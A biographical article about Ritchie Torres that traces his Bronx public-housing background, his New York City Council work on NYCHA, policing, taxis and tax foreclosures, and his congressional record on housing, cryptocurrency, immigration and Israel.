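# Ritchie Torres: from Bronx housing work to Congress and AI legislation

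## Bronx upbringing, housing work and the 2013 Council race

Ritchie Torres, a Democrat from the Bronx, has represented New York's 15th congressional district (NY-15) in the US House of Representatives since January 3, 2021. He won another term on November 3, 2026, with about 77% of the vote, according to the unofficial count in The Riverdale Press' *General Election results* (2026). Before Congress he spent seven years on the New York City Council, and before that he worked for a councilman, mostly on housing complaints.

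### Public housing, two districts and the committee stage

The New York City Housing Authority (NYCHA), the largest housing authority in the country, is the city agency that owns and runs New York's public housing. It serves 511,384 people, according to *Report on the Fiscal 2027 Preliminary Plan* (Kuhn, 2026), a finance report for the City Council. The NYCHA chapter of the city's 2026 management report lists 285,055 residents in 149,928 apartments under the conventional program, where NYCHA is the landlord and depends heavily on federal money. The rest of the people NYCHA serves live in buildings it has moved to a different federal subsidy, or rent homes with federal vouchers it administers.

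Torres has represented two districts numbered 15, one on the New York City Council and one in Congress. Council District 15, one of 51 in the city, is in the middle of the Bronx. It includes Belmont and parts of Fordham and Tremont, and had about 168,000 residents at the 2010 census. The congressional district, NY-15, has more than four times as many people. The Office of Rep. Ritchie Torres lists Mott Haven, Melrose, Soundview, Tremont and West Farms among its neighborhoods, so the two districts overlap.

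In both places a bill normally has to pass a committee before the full membership votes on it. On the Council, the speaker, whom the members choose as their leader, refers each new bill to the committee that handles its subject. The chair, in practice with the speaker's office, decides whether to hold a public hearing, where agency officials, advocates and residents testify. The sponsor then negotiates changes, often with the mayor's staff, and the committee votes. If a majority approves, the bill goes to the full Council and then to the mayor, who can sign or veto it.

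The House works in much the same way. Its Speaker refers a bill to one or more committees, and each committee's chair, a member of the majority party, chooses which bills get a hearing and a "markup," a session where members offer amendments and vote on sending the bill to the floor. A chair can usually stop a bill by not scheduling it, because any bill still pending when a two-year Congress ends expires. Members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, a majority of the House. Committees also hold oversight hearings to question the agencies in their field, often without considering a bill.

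### Throggs Neck and the first political jobs

Torres grew up in the Throggs Neck Houses, a NYCHA development in the East Bronx, and the state of his family's apartment has been part of his political case since his first campaign. Nehamas's *Personal Drive, PAC Money Fueled Pioneering Candidate*, a 2013 City Limits profile and the fullest early account, describes a two-bedroom apartment with vermin, a leaky roof and mold on the bathroom walls. Torres's campaign biography, *Meet Ritchie*, adds lead and winters without reliable heat or hot water. *Rep. Ritchie Torres*, a biography published by the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, contrasts these conditions with the more than $100 million the government was spending on a golf course across the street for Donald Trump.

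These descriptions come largely from Torres himself, not from inspection records. By 2013 he was basing specific proposals on them, including that the city classify mold as an official hazard, as it does asbestos and lead. City Limits traced his support for paid sick days to the same years, when his mother could not take time off work to care for a relative. He told The Nation, in *Meet 3 Young Politicians Changing the Way New York City Works*, that he began organizing in high school by talking to neighbors about how hard it was to get NYCHA to fix anything.

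At Herbert H. Lehman High School, Torres captained the law team, which competed in moot court. He explained in City & State's *Ritchie Torres won't follow your script* (2020) that in moot court students argue about how to interpret the law while judges question them, whereas a mock trial is about finding facts. Lehman won its first citywide competitions with Torres on the team, in 2004 and 2005. According to MIT CoLab's *Ritchie Torres*, he was also a fellow in the inaugural class of the Exploring Leadership Program at Coro New York, which trains young people in political leadership. During or after the fellowship, he spent time at the Attorney General's office and the Mayor's Office of Economic Development and Rebuilding, both listed in his entry in the New York City Campaign Finance Board's *2013 Voter Guide* (2013). The second is presumably the internship with a deputy mayor that City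 & State mentions.

When Torres was 16, his principal picked him to be "District Manager for a Day" alongside James Vacca, who then ran the office of Community Board 10 in the east Bronx. This contact later led to a job. Community boards are local advisory bodies, and their district managers are paid to take residents' complaints to city agencies. Vacca soon ran for the City Council and asked Torres to help. Norwood News' *Serious Vacca Protege Making Waves in Crowded Council Race*, a profile from May 2013, dates that campaign to 2006, but Gay City News' *Ritchie Torres* gives 2005, which must be right because the city voted in November 2005 and Vacca took his seat the following January.

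Torres finished high school in 2006 and enrolled at New York University. He left after a year because of the cost, he told reporters in 2013, and did not complete a degree. Vacca, who had become the councilman for District 13, offered him part-time work.

### What a housing director did

Torres began on Councilman Vacca's staff as a constituent liaison, following up on residents' problems, and eventually became housing director. "I worked fulltime, but I wasn't always paid fulltime," he told Gay City News.

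Norwood News described Torres, then a councilman's aide, as essentially a tenant organizer who looked for distressed buildings with bad landlords and helped the residents set up tenant associations. He went to the buildings, documented what was wrong and pressed for repairs. An aide cannot order a landlord to fix anything, but can get a case to the two bodies that can. The city's Department of Housing Preservation and Development inspects apartments and records violations of the housing code, and a housing court judge can order repairs and impose penalties.

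He also relied on the city's public data on housing violations, which lets an organizer look up a building's history. Torres credited computerization with improving code enforcement over the previous decade, but he argued that such tools worked only as well as the elected officials using them. He watched for "predatory equity," his term for speculators targeting rent-stabilized apartments and trying to force tenants out so they can charge market rents.

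City Limits traced one case that began around 2009, when the manager of an apartment building in Van Nest, in the east Bronx, removed support beams from the basement during an unlicensed renovation. Five flights up, cracks appeared in the kitchen walls of a couple who had lived there for more than three decades. Over the next months their living room floor rotted, the toilet leaked and the heat stopped. Other residents had similar problems and suspected the manager of clearing space for illegal basement apartments. One of the tenants, who said the manager refused to make repairs, called Vacca's office. Vacca and Torres came to tenants' meetings, and Torres began showing up at midnight to photograph the construction. The housing department sued, and inspectors found numerous violations. In the spring of 2012 a judge fined the manager $56,000, on top of $43,000 he already owed, and ordered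 repairs, which he carried out.

The method worked in that building, but the tenants waited about three years from the first damage to the court's order. It is unclear how much of the result to credit to Torres, since the tenants brought the complaint and city lawyers brought the suit. The manager told City Limits that Torres had staged a publicity stunt to make an example of him. In the voter guide, Torres claimed a much wider record of repairs, for "hundreds of tenants," but that figure is his own, and the New York City Campaign Finance Board prints candidates' statements as they supply them.

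### The 2013 race

The Council District 15 seat opened in 2013 because term limits barred Joel Rivera, the Council's majority leader, from running again after 12 years. He had succeeded his father, José Rivera, and the family had held the seat for almost 25 years, according to The Nation. Both Riveras backed Joel's chief of staff, Albert Alvarez.

Torres joined the race in January, after several others had declared. Late that month the New York City Central Labor Council, the umbrella group for the city's unions, interviewed candidates. It had not invited Torres because nobody there knew he was running, so he called a week ahead and asked to come. He talked about growing up in public housing, a living wage, and building affordable housing with union labor. The group endorsed him, and reports of the evening persuaded Juan Antigua, who had been close to supporting another candidate, to become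 his campaign manager. The Nation dates Torres's decision to run to February, which conflicts with the January interview.

Vacca backed Torres from early on, and over the following months the Teamsters, the teachers' union and the main unions of building and healthcare workers did too. The Working Families Party, a small labor-aligned party that often gives Democrats its own line on the ballot, also endorsed him. So did the political wing of the Council's Progressive Caucus, which introduced him to Brooklyn-based organizing groups and gave him a mentor in Melissa Mark-Viverito, the next Council speaker. Bronx Borough President Ruben Diaz Jr. and State Senator Gustavo Rivera supported him as well. Torres was young and little known in January, but by September he was one of the best-connected candidates in the borough.

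Torres was also running as an openly gay man in what he called the Bible Belt of New York City. He later told City & State that he felt he owed voters honesty about who he was. He said at the time that opposition to him for being gay never went beyond a "whisper campaign." But one rival, the Rev. Joel Bauza, was an ally of Ruben Diaz Sr., the borough president's father and the state senator who had led the fight against same-sex marriage in New York. The healthcare union's political director joked to City Limits that annoying Diaz Sr. was part of the appeal of endorsing Torres.

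The bigger complication was that one of Torres's opponents had the same name as the departing councilman, Joel Rivera. The opponent was a community activist, unrelated to the councilman, who neither lived nor had his campaign office in the district. His mailers and posters carried no photograph, so a voter who had been choosing "Joel Rivera" for 12 years could easily have taken him for the incumbent. After heavy criticism he promised to use his middle name, and he appears in the returns as Joel Ray or Joel R. Rivera. Rivals also questioned Torres's local roots, since the Throggs Neck Houses are in another part of the Bronx. Norwood News first reported that Torres had only recently moved to the district, then issued a correction saying he had lived there for more than three years.

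Much of the money came from outside the campaigns. Jobs for New York, a political action committee (PAC) formed by the Real Estate Board of New York and several unions, spent $267,212 in support of Torres and $110,655 against Joel R. Rivera, according to Norwood News' *Ritchie Torres, the Freshest of New Faces in Bronx Politics*. Torres's own campaign spent about $170,000. The PAC could legally spend without limit as long as it did not coordinate with him. Opponents called him a lapdog for the real estate industry. Torres answered that he had never sought or wanted the PAC's help, but he did not publicly denounce it and said that doing so would have changed nothing. There was some evidence for this, since the PAC kept spending on Laurie Cumbo's Council race in Brooklyn after she repudiated it.

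It is unclear whether the spending won him the seat. Torres credited door-knocking. He estimated that the district had about 6,000 likely voters, many of them in four- and five-story walk-ups, and Antigua said that Torres had knocked on over 5,000 doors. Still, the PAC spent almost $50 for each of the roughly 7,700 people who voted in the primary, enough to pay for a lot of mail. The healthcare union's political director thought that the real estate industry wanted to be seen backing winners after a poor record in earlier Council races. Of the 23 candidates the PAC endorsed that year, 17 won.

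Torres won the September 10 Democratic primary with 36.05% of the vote in a field of six, according to unofficial figures published the next day in Norwood News' *Riding Widespread Institutional Support, Torres and Cohen Breeze to Primary Wins*. Joel Ray Rivera had 21.8% and Cynthia Thompkins 20.74%. Alvarez finished fourth with 9.22% despite the Rivera family's backing, ahead of Raquel Batista (7.30%) and Bauza (5.51%). Council primaries had no runoff, so Torres needed only a plurality. He received 2,771 votes in the final count.

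Democrats outnumbered Republicans 11 to 1 in the Bronx, so the primary had in effect filled the seat. Two of the candidates who lost it stayed in the race, Rivera as a Republican and Bauza on the Conservative line. The New York City Board of Elections' *Statement and Return Report for Certification* (2013) lists 9,603 votes for Torres out of 10,536 cast on November 5, or 91.1%. He received 262 of his votes on the Working Families line and the rest on the Democratic line. Rivera received 758 votes and Bauza 154.

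The result made Torres, at 25, the first openly gay elected official from the Bronx and the youngest member of the Council. He already planned to go after NYCHA, which he told City Limits that autumn was "arguably the worst slumlord in the city." He acknowledged the authority's $14 billion budget shortfall and wanted the city to put in more of its own money to clear the repair backlog as federal funding declined. He also complained that the Council almost never used its power to subpoena city officials. Torres took his seat on January 1, 2014, and within weeks was chairing the Committee on Public Housing.

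## New York City Council, 2014 to 2020

After his election, Torres, a former NYCHA tenant, asked for and became chair of the Committee on Public Housing, which gave him the job of questioning NYCHA's managers. He first took up heating outages. In January 2014, temporary boilers were failing at developments that Superstorm Sandy had flooded in 2012. Mark Treyger, another new member, asked for help with the outages in his Coney Island district, according to City & State, and Torres made them a priority although his own district had fewer. In February, they held the first Council hearing inside a NYCHA complex, where hundreds of residents testified. City & State reports that a week later the mayor and Senator Charles Schumer announced $3 billion in federal disaster money for NYCHA. The hearing can at most have added some pressure, because a grant of that size takes much longer than a week to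 negotiate.

### Lead paint and evictions at NYCHA

City and federal rules require NYCHA to do yearly inspections of every apartment where it has not ruled out lead paint. The rules covered about 55,000 apartments, and NYCHA's own records showed children under six living in at least 4,200 of them. The city's Department of Investigation found that NYCHA had not done these inspections since 2013 but had told the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) that it was following the rules. The department's commissioner, Mark Peters, presented the findings to Torres's committee on December 5, 2017. He testified that senior NYCHA staff had known about the city violations since 2015, and that NYCHA's chair, Shola Olatoye, had known about the city and federal violations since early 2016 (*Testimony of Mark G. Peters*, 2017).

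Olatoye signed another false certificate that October. "I had no intention of filing a false certification," she told Torres at the hearing, as The Ink reported. She said she had told HUD by phone that the city was working toward compliance and had thought the call was enough.

Torres then asked whether the workers who had inspected apartments with young children had HUD certification. Olatoye, under oath, said yes when he pressed her. Peters had his staff check the inspectors against the list of certified employees, and none was on it. His staff also interviewed 86 of the workers, and more than 85% said they had not taken the short online certification course, according to WNYC's *Public Housing Chief Misstated Lead Paint Fact, Investigator Says* (2018). "It's either deception or dereliction of duty," Torres said. NYCHA replied that Olatoye had been truthful and had relied on what her staff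 told her.

The investigators had uncovered the missed inspections and made them public before the hearing. Torres's questioning led to the second discovery, about the inspectors. He also campaigned for an independent monitor. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, he called it the "only hope" of restoring confidence in NYCHA's leadership. Peters wanted a monitor too, and offered his own department for the job. He agreed that the federal government had badly underfunded NYCHA, but said that the safety failures in his report would cost relatively little to fix. NYCHA got a monitor in 2019, under an agreement with the federal government.

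Torres also helped win money for housing outside NYCHA. Concourse Village, a cooperative of nearly 1,900 apartments in the South Bronx, received $3 million, and Dennis Lane Apartments, in his district, got nearly $1 million for renovation. Both belong to Mitchell-Lama, a program that subsidizes rentals and co-ops for people with limited incomes.

In August 2019, by then chairing a different committee, Torres returned to the subject of NYCHA, this time to its eviction cases against tenants. A 2017 city law had begun providing free lawyers to low-income tenants facing eviction. Torres and Vanessa Gibson, another Bronx member, proposed an expansion that would give NYCHA tenants more legal help. Torres said that 838 families had lost their homes to NYCHA evictions in 2018. Supporters also pointed out that 84% of tenants with lawyers had kept their homes. That figure comes from a City of New York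 report and covers households across the city whose city-funded lawyers represented them in housing court. It does not show how NYCHA tenants in particular would do, or how many of those households would have stayed without a lawyer.

### The Right to Know Act

Torres's hardest fight in his first term was over the Right to Know Act, a pair of policing bills that he and Antonio Reynoso of Brooklyn reintroduced in 2014. Reynoso's bill covered searches that require a person's consent. Torres's required officers to identify themselves, because many complaints failed when nobody could identify the officer involved. In 2016 the council speaker, Melissa Mark-Viverito, agreed to let the New York Police Department (NYPD) adopt some of the changes as internal rules rather than law. Torres rejected that deal as "too narrow in scope," according to DNAinfo (2016).

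The following year he made his own deal. The final text, the New York City Council's *Int. No. 182-D*, requires police officers to give their name, rank and command, and usually a reason, when they question a suspect, stop a pedestrian on reasonable suspicion, frisk or search someone, or stop cars at a checkpoint. If there is no arrest or summons, they must also offer a business card. The compromise left out ordinary traffic stops and what the NYPD calls level 1 encounters, in which an officer who does not suspect a crime approaches someone for information and the person may walk away.

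Advocates thought these omissions gutted the bill. Writing for the New York Civil Liberties Union, Michael Sisitzky argued in *A Backroom Deal Threatens to Weaken Real Police Reform in New York* that most encounters begin without any suspicion of a crime, so officers could question and harass people without having to identify themselves. The final bill entitles anyone who asks to a card, but Sisitzky answered that people facing an abusive officer are often too frightened to ask. He acknowledged that nobody systematically counts these encounters, which makes it hard to say how much of the original bill was lost. Community groups were also angry about being shut out of the last negotiations. In *NYC Council Shouldn't Take City Backwards by Undermining Police Reform*, Bandele (2017) accused Torres of misleading them.

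Torres answered that the bill still covered the encounters most likely to escalate, and that young people of color could not wait for a better one. He warned that including traffic stops might backfire, since officers who had to hand over a card might write hundreds of thousands of extra summonses to justify the stops. He also told colleagues that the mayor would have refused to carry out a stronger law and that a court might have struck it down. City Limits asked whether this let the police set the terms of their own work. Torres replied in a letter that the NYPD had opposed any Council regulation of street encounters from the start, and that the Council and the mayor have separate powers and have to negotiate. He added that Reynoso's bill, which advocates still supported, had changed more than his, from requiring consent to requiring guidance about consent.

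The Council passed Torres's bill on December 19, 2017, by 27 votes to 20 with three abstentions, its closest vote of the four-year session. Reynoso's bill passed 37 to 13. Jumaane Williams, a co-sponsor of Torres's bill, argued against the final version. Torres said in his speech that he would stand by the deal "even if it means I am no longer beloved in progressive circles" (NYN Media, *Torres defends police reform bill in emotional speech ahead of Council's closest*, 2017). He was less certain after the protests in the summer of 2020, when he told City & State that he still wondered whether he had been right to compromise over the advocates' objections, and that the Council could have gone further with the new momentum.

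### Taxi medallions

Torres ran for speaker at the end of 2017 but lost to Corey Johnson, who in January 2018 made him chair of a strengthened Committee on Oversight and Investigations, which could investigate any part of city government. It began with NYCHA again, holding a hearing on broken heating that February, according to Streetsblog New York City's *Placard Abuse, Construction Dysfunction, and Hit-and-Runs May End Up in the Crosshairs* (2018). The committee's best-known inquiry was into taxis.

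A medallion is the city permit that allows a yellow cab to pick up passengers who hail it on the street. The city has limited the number of medallions since 1937, and there were 13,587 in 2019. Owners can sell them, so a medallion was an investment as well as a license. The price rose from about $200,000 in 2002 to more than $1 million in 2014. By November 2019 the average had fallen to $164,518, according to the New York City Council.

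Thousands of drivers, most of them immigrants, had borrowed heavily to buy a taxi medallion. Many had to refinance about every three years, when their loans came due in full. While prices were rising, lenders encouraged them to borrow more against the medallion each time, and some used the money to buy a home or send children to college. As a result, many owed more than $600,000, whatever they had originally paid. More than 950 filed for bankruptcy. At least eight cab drivers killed themselves in the year before the Council's June 2019 hearing, according to Gothamist's *'This Is Not How America Treats Its People'* (2019).

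Torres's committee had asked the Taxi and Limousine Commission (TLC) for 22 years of documents in November 2018, six months before a New York Times investigation made the loans a scandal. Gothamist's *De Blasio Announces Investigation Into Exploitative Taxi Industry After Years Of Neglect* reported that he accused the agency of obstructing the inquiry. The TLC said that it had handed over more than 2,500 pages and that the Council's lawyers had called this satisfactory.

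On the morning of the hearing, June 24, 2019, the Council obtained a memo that the city had earlier claimed did not exist. Gary Roth, a city urban planner, had written it in late 2010 or early 2011, warning that medallion prices had reached unsustainable levels and that some drivers were taking out loans they could not afford. The city still held more auctions. Torres projected the city's advertisements on a screen, including one that called medallions "better than the stock market" and another that promised a "worry-free retirement." "Was that misleading?" he asked the TLC's acting commissioner, Bill Heinzen, according to Pulse Uganda's *Taxi officials are grilled over lending crisis*, a reprint of the Times' report. Heinzen, who had joined in 2015, said he could not speak to the past.

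Heinzen (2019) gave a fuller defense in his prepared statement, *Testimony of William Heinzen, Acting Commissioner*. He told the committee that the TLC had no power over lenders and could not change or cancel a loan. The federal regulator of credit unions could, he said, and its own audit showed that it had known about the unsound lending since October 2011 but did nothing until April 2014. It then told lenders to shorten repayment periods, which raised drivers' monthly payments just as medallions were losing value. Heinzen also blamed part of the decline on competition from Uber and similar apps, and noted that people had reported many abuses in refinancing, which the TLC had no authority to review.

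These are good reasons to hold lenders and federal officials responsible for the loans, but they do not explain why the city, which sold the medallions, advertised them as a safe investment even though one of its own employees had warned about the price. The memo was also written before Uber became a serious competitor. Heinzen eventually accepted responsibility for the TLC's part in making the crisis worse, though reporters disagreed about whether he had apologized. The state attorney general, Letitia James, later accused the TLC of defrauding hundreds of buyers, partly by setting an artificial minimum for bids, according to Good Morning America.

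Torres and Johnson proposed an Office of Financial Stability inside the TLC to watch for speculation and collusion in the medallion market. The TLC supported the aim but said that a unit it was already setting up could do the work.

### Third Party Transfer

A month later, Torres's committee turned to homeowners. The Council had created the Third Party Transfer program in 1996 to collect unpaid taxes and rescue buildings in bad repair. The city's housing and finance departments run the program. The city forecloses on a building with tax debts and gives it to a nonprofit, which holds it until a developer takes over and renovates it.

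The "block pick-up requirement" was one of two features that made the program unusually harsh. According to the Third Party Transfer Working Group (2021), a panel the city later set up to review the program, when the city selected a building, it also had to include every other property on the block that had owed taxes for a set period, usually one year, but three for small homes and some co-ops. A family with a modest debt could therefore face foreclosure because of a neglected building down the street.

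The other was that owners lost all their equity. In an ordinary foreclosure the property is sold, the creditors take what they are owed, and the owner keeps the rest. Under Third Party Transfer the city gave the building away, so nothing was left for the owner. In the last round, one owner stood to lose a building worth about $2.2 million over a debt of $2,200.

Torres and Robert Cornegy, a Brooklyn member who chaired the housing committee, published a report on that round in July 2019. Half of the 420 properties the city had selected did not meet the first test for a "distressed" building, which is a debt of at least 15% of its value. Those 210 properties owed 3% on average, and three owed nothing, according to Mena's *Properties are unlawfully targeted for seizure, says probe into city housing program* (2019). The list also included about 100 co-ops that tenants had formed decades earlier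 in abandoned buildings bought cheaply from the city. Nearly half of the 420 properties were in Central Brooklyn and none was on Staten Island, according to PoliticsNY's *City Council Forensic Study Finds Glaring Discrepancies In TPT Program* (2019). Cornegy said the program was taking homes from Black and Latino owners.

Housing Commissioner Louise Carroll replied that the law required the city to include whole blocks, according to The Habitat Group's *City Council Criticizes City's Third-Party Transfer Program*. The aim was to get owners to pay, and most did. The city took only 62 of the 420 buildings (Mena gives 65), and those owed more than $800,000 on average. According to the working group's report, the city contacted owners at least 70 times, and owners could still pay or agree to a payment plan for four months after losing in court.

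Carroll's figures matter because the Council's most striking number counts buildings that the city threatened to take. Only four of the buildings it took were below the 15% threshold. But the block rule cannot explain the whole list, since 83 of the properties that were not distressed did not share a block with a distressed one.

The working group acknowledged in 2021 that the rules covered buildings with "nominal tax delinquencies." In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled in a Minnesota case that a government that seizes a home for unpaid taxes cannot keep the value beyond the debt. The city had stopped running new rounds of the program by then, but The Real Deal's *The Daily Dirt* (2024) reported on a Council bill to revive it in a different form. The debate continued in March 2026, when Jumaane Williams, by then the city's public advocate, proposed a two-year moratorium in intro.nyc's *NYC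 Council Introduction 760* (2026).

### Tips, cash and face scans

Torres also wrote bills requiring businesses to disclose practices that affected customers and workers. In April 2019 he targeted delivery apps such as DoorDash and Instacart, which were counting customers' tips toward the pay they had promised workers. If a worker was due $10 for a delivery and the customer tipped $4, the company could contribute only $6. His bill would have required companies to disclose this in their terms of service or in a notice during payment. He hoped the Council would eventually ban the practice.

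Torres moved directly to ban stores from refusing cash. Owners said taking only cards was faster and reduced the risk of robbery. Torres objected that it shut out people without bank accounts, about 12% of New Yorkers in 2013. His legislation fined stores and restaurants that refused cash or charged more for using it, though they could still refuse bills larger than $20. The Council passed the ban in January 2020.

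His last significant Council bill concerned technology that identifies people by their faces, fingerprints or voices. The New York City Council's *Int. No. 1170-A* lists Torres first among its 12 sponsors. It passed on December 10, 2020, three weeks before he left for Congress, and became law in January without the mayor's signature. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 3* (2021) requires any store, restaurant or entertainment venue that collects this identifying data from customers to put up a clear sign saying so at its entrances. Nobody may sell the data or trade it for anything of value. Customers can sue for $5,000 over a deliberate sale, or for $500 over a missing sign if they have first given the business 30 days to put one up. The law does not apply to government agencies. Banks do not need a sign, and neither do businesses that record ordinary security footage but do not run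 it through identification software or share it with anyone except the police.

The AI Disclosure Act, which Torres introduced in Congress in 2023, takes the same approach of requiring disclosure instead of banning a technology. The weakness of this approach in the biometric law is that customers who object to being scanned can only shop elsewhere. As of March 2026, the city still let businesses scan customers if they posted a sign, according to Biometric Update. A bill before the Council, intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 213* (2026), would bar businesses from using the technology to identify customers.

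## Election to Congress and committee work, 2019 to 2026

In July 2019, Torres announced he would run for Congress in NY-15. José Serrano, the Democrat who held the seat, was retiring after a diagnosis of Parkinson's disease. Torres said he wanted to overhaul public housing, and that anyone serious about concentrated poverty had to make policy at the national level. NY-15 is one of the safest Democratic seats in the country, so the primary would in effect choose the winner, as it had in 2013.

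### The 2020 primary

Rubén Díaz Sr., the Pentecostal minister and opponent of same-sex marriage, drew the most attention of Torres's rivals. By then, Díaz also sat on the City Council. In February 2019 he had said the Council was "controlled by homosexuals," and the Council responded by dissolving the subcommittee he chaired. Torres called him "temperamentally and ideologically indistinguishable" from Donald Trump. State Assemblyman Michael Blake, Councilman Ydanis Rodríguez, Samelys López and several others also ran.

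The winner again needed only a plurality, and most of the dozen candidates were to Díaz's left, so Díaz could have won with a small share of the vote. Torres had raised about $500,000 by July 2019, compared with Díaz's $80,000, and two national groups that support LGBTQ candidates endorsed Torres.

Critics objected that he was willing to take donations from the real estate industry, a complaint that went back to the PAC spending in 2013. The complaint was awkward for a candidate known for going after landlords. But Torres also wanted to end local bans on apartment buildings, a change that both developers and many housing advocates support, so the donations alone do not show that he changed a position to please donors.

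The June 23, 2020 primary took six weeks to settle because the pandemic had led far more people than usual to vote by mail. Torres had 12,421 votes, or 29.44%, in the first count, according to Bronx Times' *Torres declares victory in NY-15 congressional race* (2020). Blake had 18.74% and Díaz 14.3%. Many election tables still show these figures, which leave out the absentee ballots. Metro Weekly reported that Torres's lead over Blake grew from 4,516 votes on primary night to more than 8,000 in the Board of Elections' final tally. Norwood News' *After Lengthy Count, Torres Wins 15th Congressional District Primary* (2020) put his final share at 32.2%.

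About two-thirds of primary voters had chosen someone else, but Torres won the general election in November with 88.9% of the vote. He became the first openly gay Afro-Latino member of Congress. He and Mondaire Jones, who won a seat north of the city the same day, were also the first openly gay Black men elected to Congress.

### The Financial Services Committee

Torres has sat on the Financial Services Committee since his first term. In the 117th Congress (2021 to 2023) he was also on the Homeland Security Committee, and in the 118th (2023 to 2025) he joined the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The select committee can investigate and make recommendations but, unlike Financial Services, cannot send bills to the floor.

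The committee writes the laws on banks, stock markets, insurance and federal housing programs. It also questions the officials who carry out those laws, including the heads of HUD and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the sale of stocks and other investments. Its subcommittees include one for housing and insurance, one for capital markets, and one for digital assets, financial technology and AI.

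NY-15 is the poorest congressional district in the country, with a median household income of about $47,000, and it has a lot of public housing. Because HUD funds and regulates NYCHA, a seat on Financial Services let Torres continue his Council work on public housing. But a different committee, Appropriations, decides how much HUD gets each year.

City & State's *How Ritchie Torres, diehard Israel supporter, easily survived a brutal primary cycle* reports that more than $3 billion for NYCHA repairs has reached Torres's district since his election. It is hard to say how much credit he should get for this federal money, because HUD distributes most of its repair money to housing authorities by formula, and New York's senators and other House members also lobby for it.

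Torres's role is clearer in smaller local projects, which take up much of his office's time. In 2026 press releases, he announced $500,000 for a youth center in the Bronx and the completion of $3 million in outdoor lighting at Jackson Houses, a NYCHA development. He also joined Governor Kathy Hochul to announce nearly $10 million in state funding for a cardiac unit at Lincoln Hospital, and pressed the Bronx postmaster about late mail.

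### Housing, cryptocurrency and Chinese companies

The largest piece of housing legislation during Torres's time on the committee is the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, a bipartisan bill that became law in July 2026. It mainly aims to increase homebuilding by easing federal rules, an approach close to the one Torres ran on in 2019. He issued a statement when it became law, but the leaders of the housing committees in both chambers did most of the work on it. The law leaves NYCHA's shortage of repair money largely unchanged. Maxine Waters of California, the committee's top Democrat, wants to follow it with a large increase in federal housing spending, according to Roll Call's *‘Tough road’ seen for Waters' rivals at Financial Services* (2026).

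Torres has often disagreed with other Democrats on cryptocurrency. He belongs to the Congressional Blockchain Caucus, a group of members interested in the technology behind digital currencies, and the industry regards him as an ally. He was a prominent critic of Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC under President Biden. Gensler argued that most digital tokens were securities, like stocks, and that existing law required the companies selling them to register. The SEC sued companies that did not. Torres called this "regulation by enforcement," meaning that companies learned the rules only when the agency took them to court.

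Who is right depends on whether the old law was clear enough. If it was, the companies were breaking it and lawsuits were the normal remedy; if not, Congress or the SEC should have written rules first. Supporters of strict enforcement also worry that ordinary investors can lose their savings while Congress debates. That argument has some force in a district as poor as NY-15, and it resembles the one Torres himself made about taxi medallions.

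He took a similar position on betting markets. He and several writers and political analysts urged the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures and similar contracts, to let Americans bet on US elections through platforms such as Kalshi. They argued that legal markets would increase trust in democracy and that a ban would push people toward unsafe ones. Critics feared the betting would instead damage confidence in elections. But Torres has not opposed all enforcement. In July 2026 he pressed the SEC about a new product from Trump Media, the president's social media company, that his office called an "Insider Trading API."

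Concerns about China are another reason Torres wants tighter rules. In June 2026, he and Don Graves, a deputy commerce secretary under Biden, wrote in the Washington Post about what Torres's office described as Chinese exploitation of US financial markets. A year earlier, he signed a letter led by Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey asking Trump to stop extending the legal deadline for TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban. Torres has also worked on bills about Chinese AI.

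### A move toward the center

Torres was a delegate for Bernie Sanders in 2016. In his first two years in Congress, he voted with Biden's position every time, according to FiveThirtyEight. His views on policing and immigration have since changed considerably.

During the protests of 2020, Torres called for a "radical redistribution of resources" from policing to social services, and took credit for helping to cut the NYPD's budget. By February 2022 he was saying "good riddance" to the movement to defund the police. After Trump won the 2024 election, Torres, who had supported defunding himself, blamed his party's "far-left flank" and said that most Democrats had never endorsed it.

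On immigration, Torres was an original cosponsor in 2021 of the New Way Forward Act, which would have ended mandatory detention and decriminalized crossing the border without permission. In March 2024 he voted against the Laken Riley Act, which requires federal agents to detain undocumented immigrants accused of theft and similar offenses. In January 2025 he voted for it, one of 48 Democrats to do so and one of seven who had switched. He acknowledged that he had started out on the left on migration, and said he would no longer defend "anyone who commits any crime." This does not quite answer the main objection to the law, that it covers people accused but not convicted.

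He has not moved right on everything. In 2023 he was one of 46 Democrats who voted against Biden's deal with House Republicans to raise the debt limit, because it extended work requirements for food aid to people in their early fifties and took money from the Internal Revenue Service. In August 2026 he and George Latimer, a Democrat from Westchester, visited Delaney Hall, an immigration detention center in New Jersey. They then introduced a bill that would require Immigration and Customs Enforcement to tell families about deaths and medical emergencies in custody.

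State Senator Gustavo Rivera, who supported Torres in 2013 but has generally criticized him since, told City & State that Torres shifts when he needs to, "in a very shrewd way." Torres's explanation is that Democrats should take positions most Americans share. Both could be true, since Torres could have changed his mind and also benefited politically.

### Israel

Torres's support for Israel predates these changes. He called himself pro-Israel before he entered Congress. After the 2020 election, he said he would not join the Squad, a group of left-wing House Democrats, because they refused to condemn the movement to boycott, divest from and sanction Israel. He contrasted that movement with the Abraham Accords, which he considered a "path to peace." Under those 2020 agreements, several Arab states established relations with Israel. In 2022 he supported a two-state solution, with a Palestinian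 state alongside Israel.

The war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, made his position much more contentious. That November he rejected calls for a ceasefire and called the charge that Israel was committing genocide a "blood libel," a term for the old false accusation that Jews murder Christian children. He was also one of 22 Democrats who voted to censure Rashida Tlaib, the only Palestinian American in the House, over her comments about the attack and her use of the slogan "from the river to the sea." In February 2024 he left the Congressional Progressive Caucus over the conflict. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed placing antisemitism monitors at some colleges. In April he voted for military aid to Israel, Ukraine and Taiwan.

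Critics, including Jewish Voice for Peace and other progressive Jews, say Torres defends Israel's conduct in Gaza almost without reservation and treats criticism of it as antisemitism. When the comedian Adam Friedland pressed him in an interview about the history behind the war, Torres replied that it sounded like "you're justifying antisemitism." Torres says that hostility to Israel has often become hostility to Jews, especially on campuses after October 7, and that progressives can support Israel for the same reasons they support other democracies under attack.

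Critics also point to donations made through the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), the main pro-Israel lobbying group. Donors have given him $1.6 million through it, one of the highest totals in the House, according to City & State. He held his position on Israel before he received the donations, though they may make it harder for him to change it. By 2026 he was speaking about Israel less often, but his positions were the same.

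### The 2026 elections

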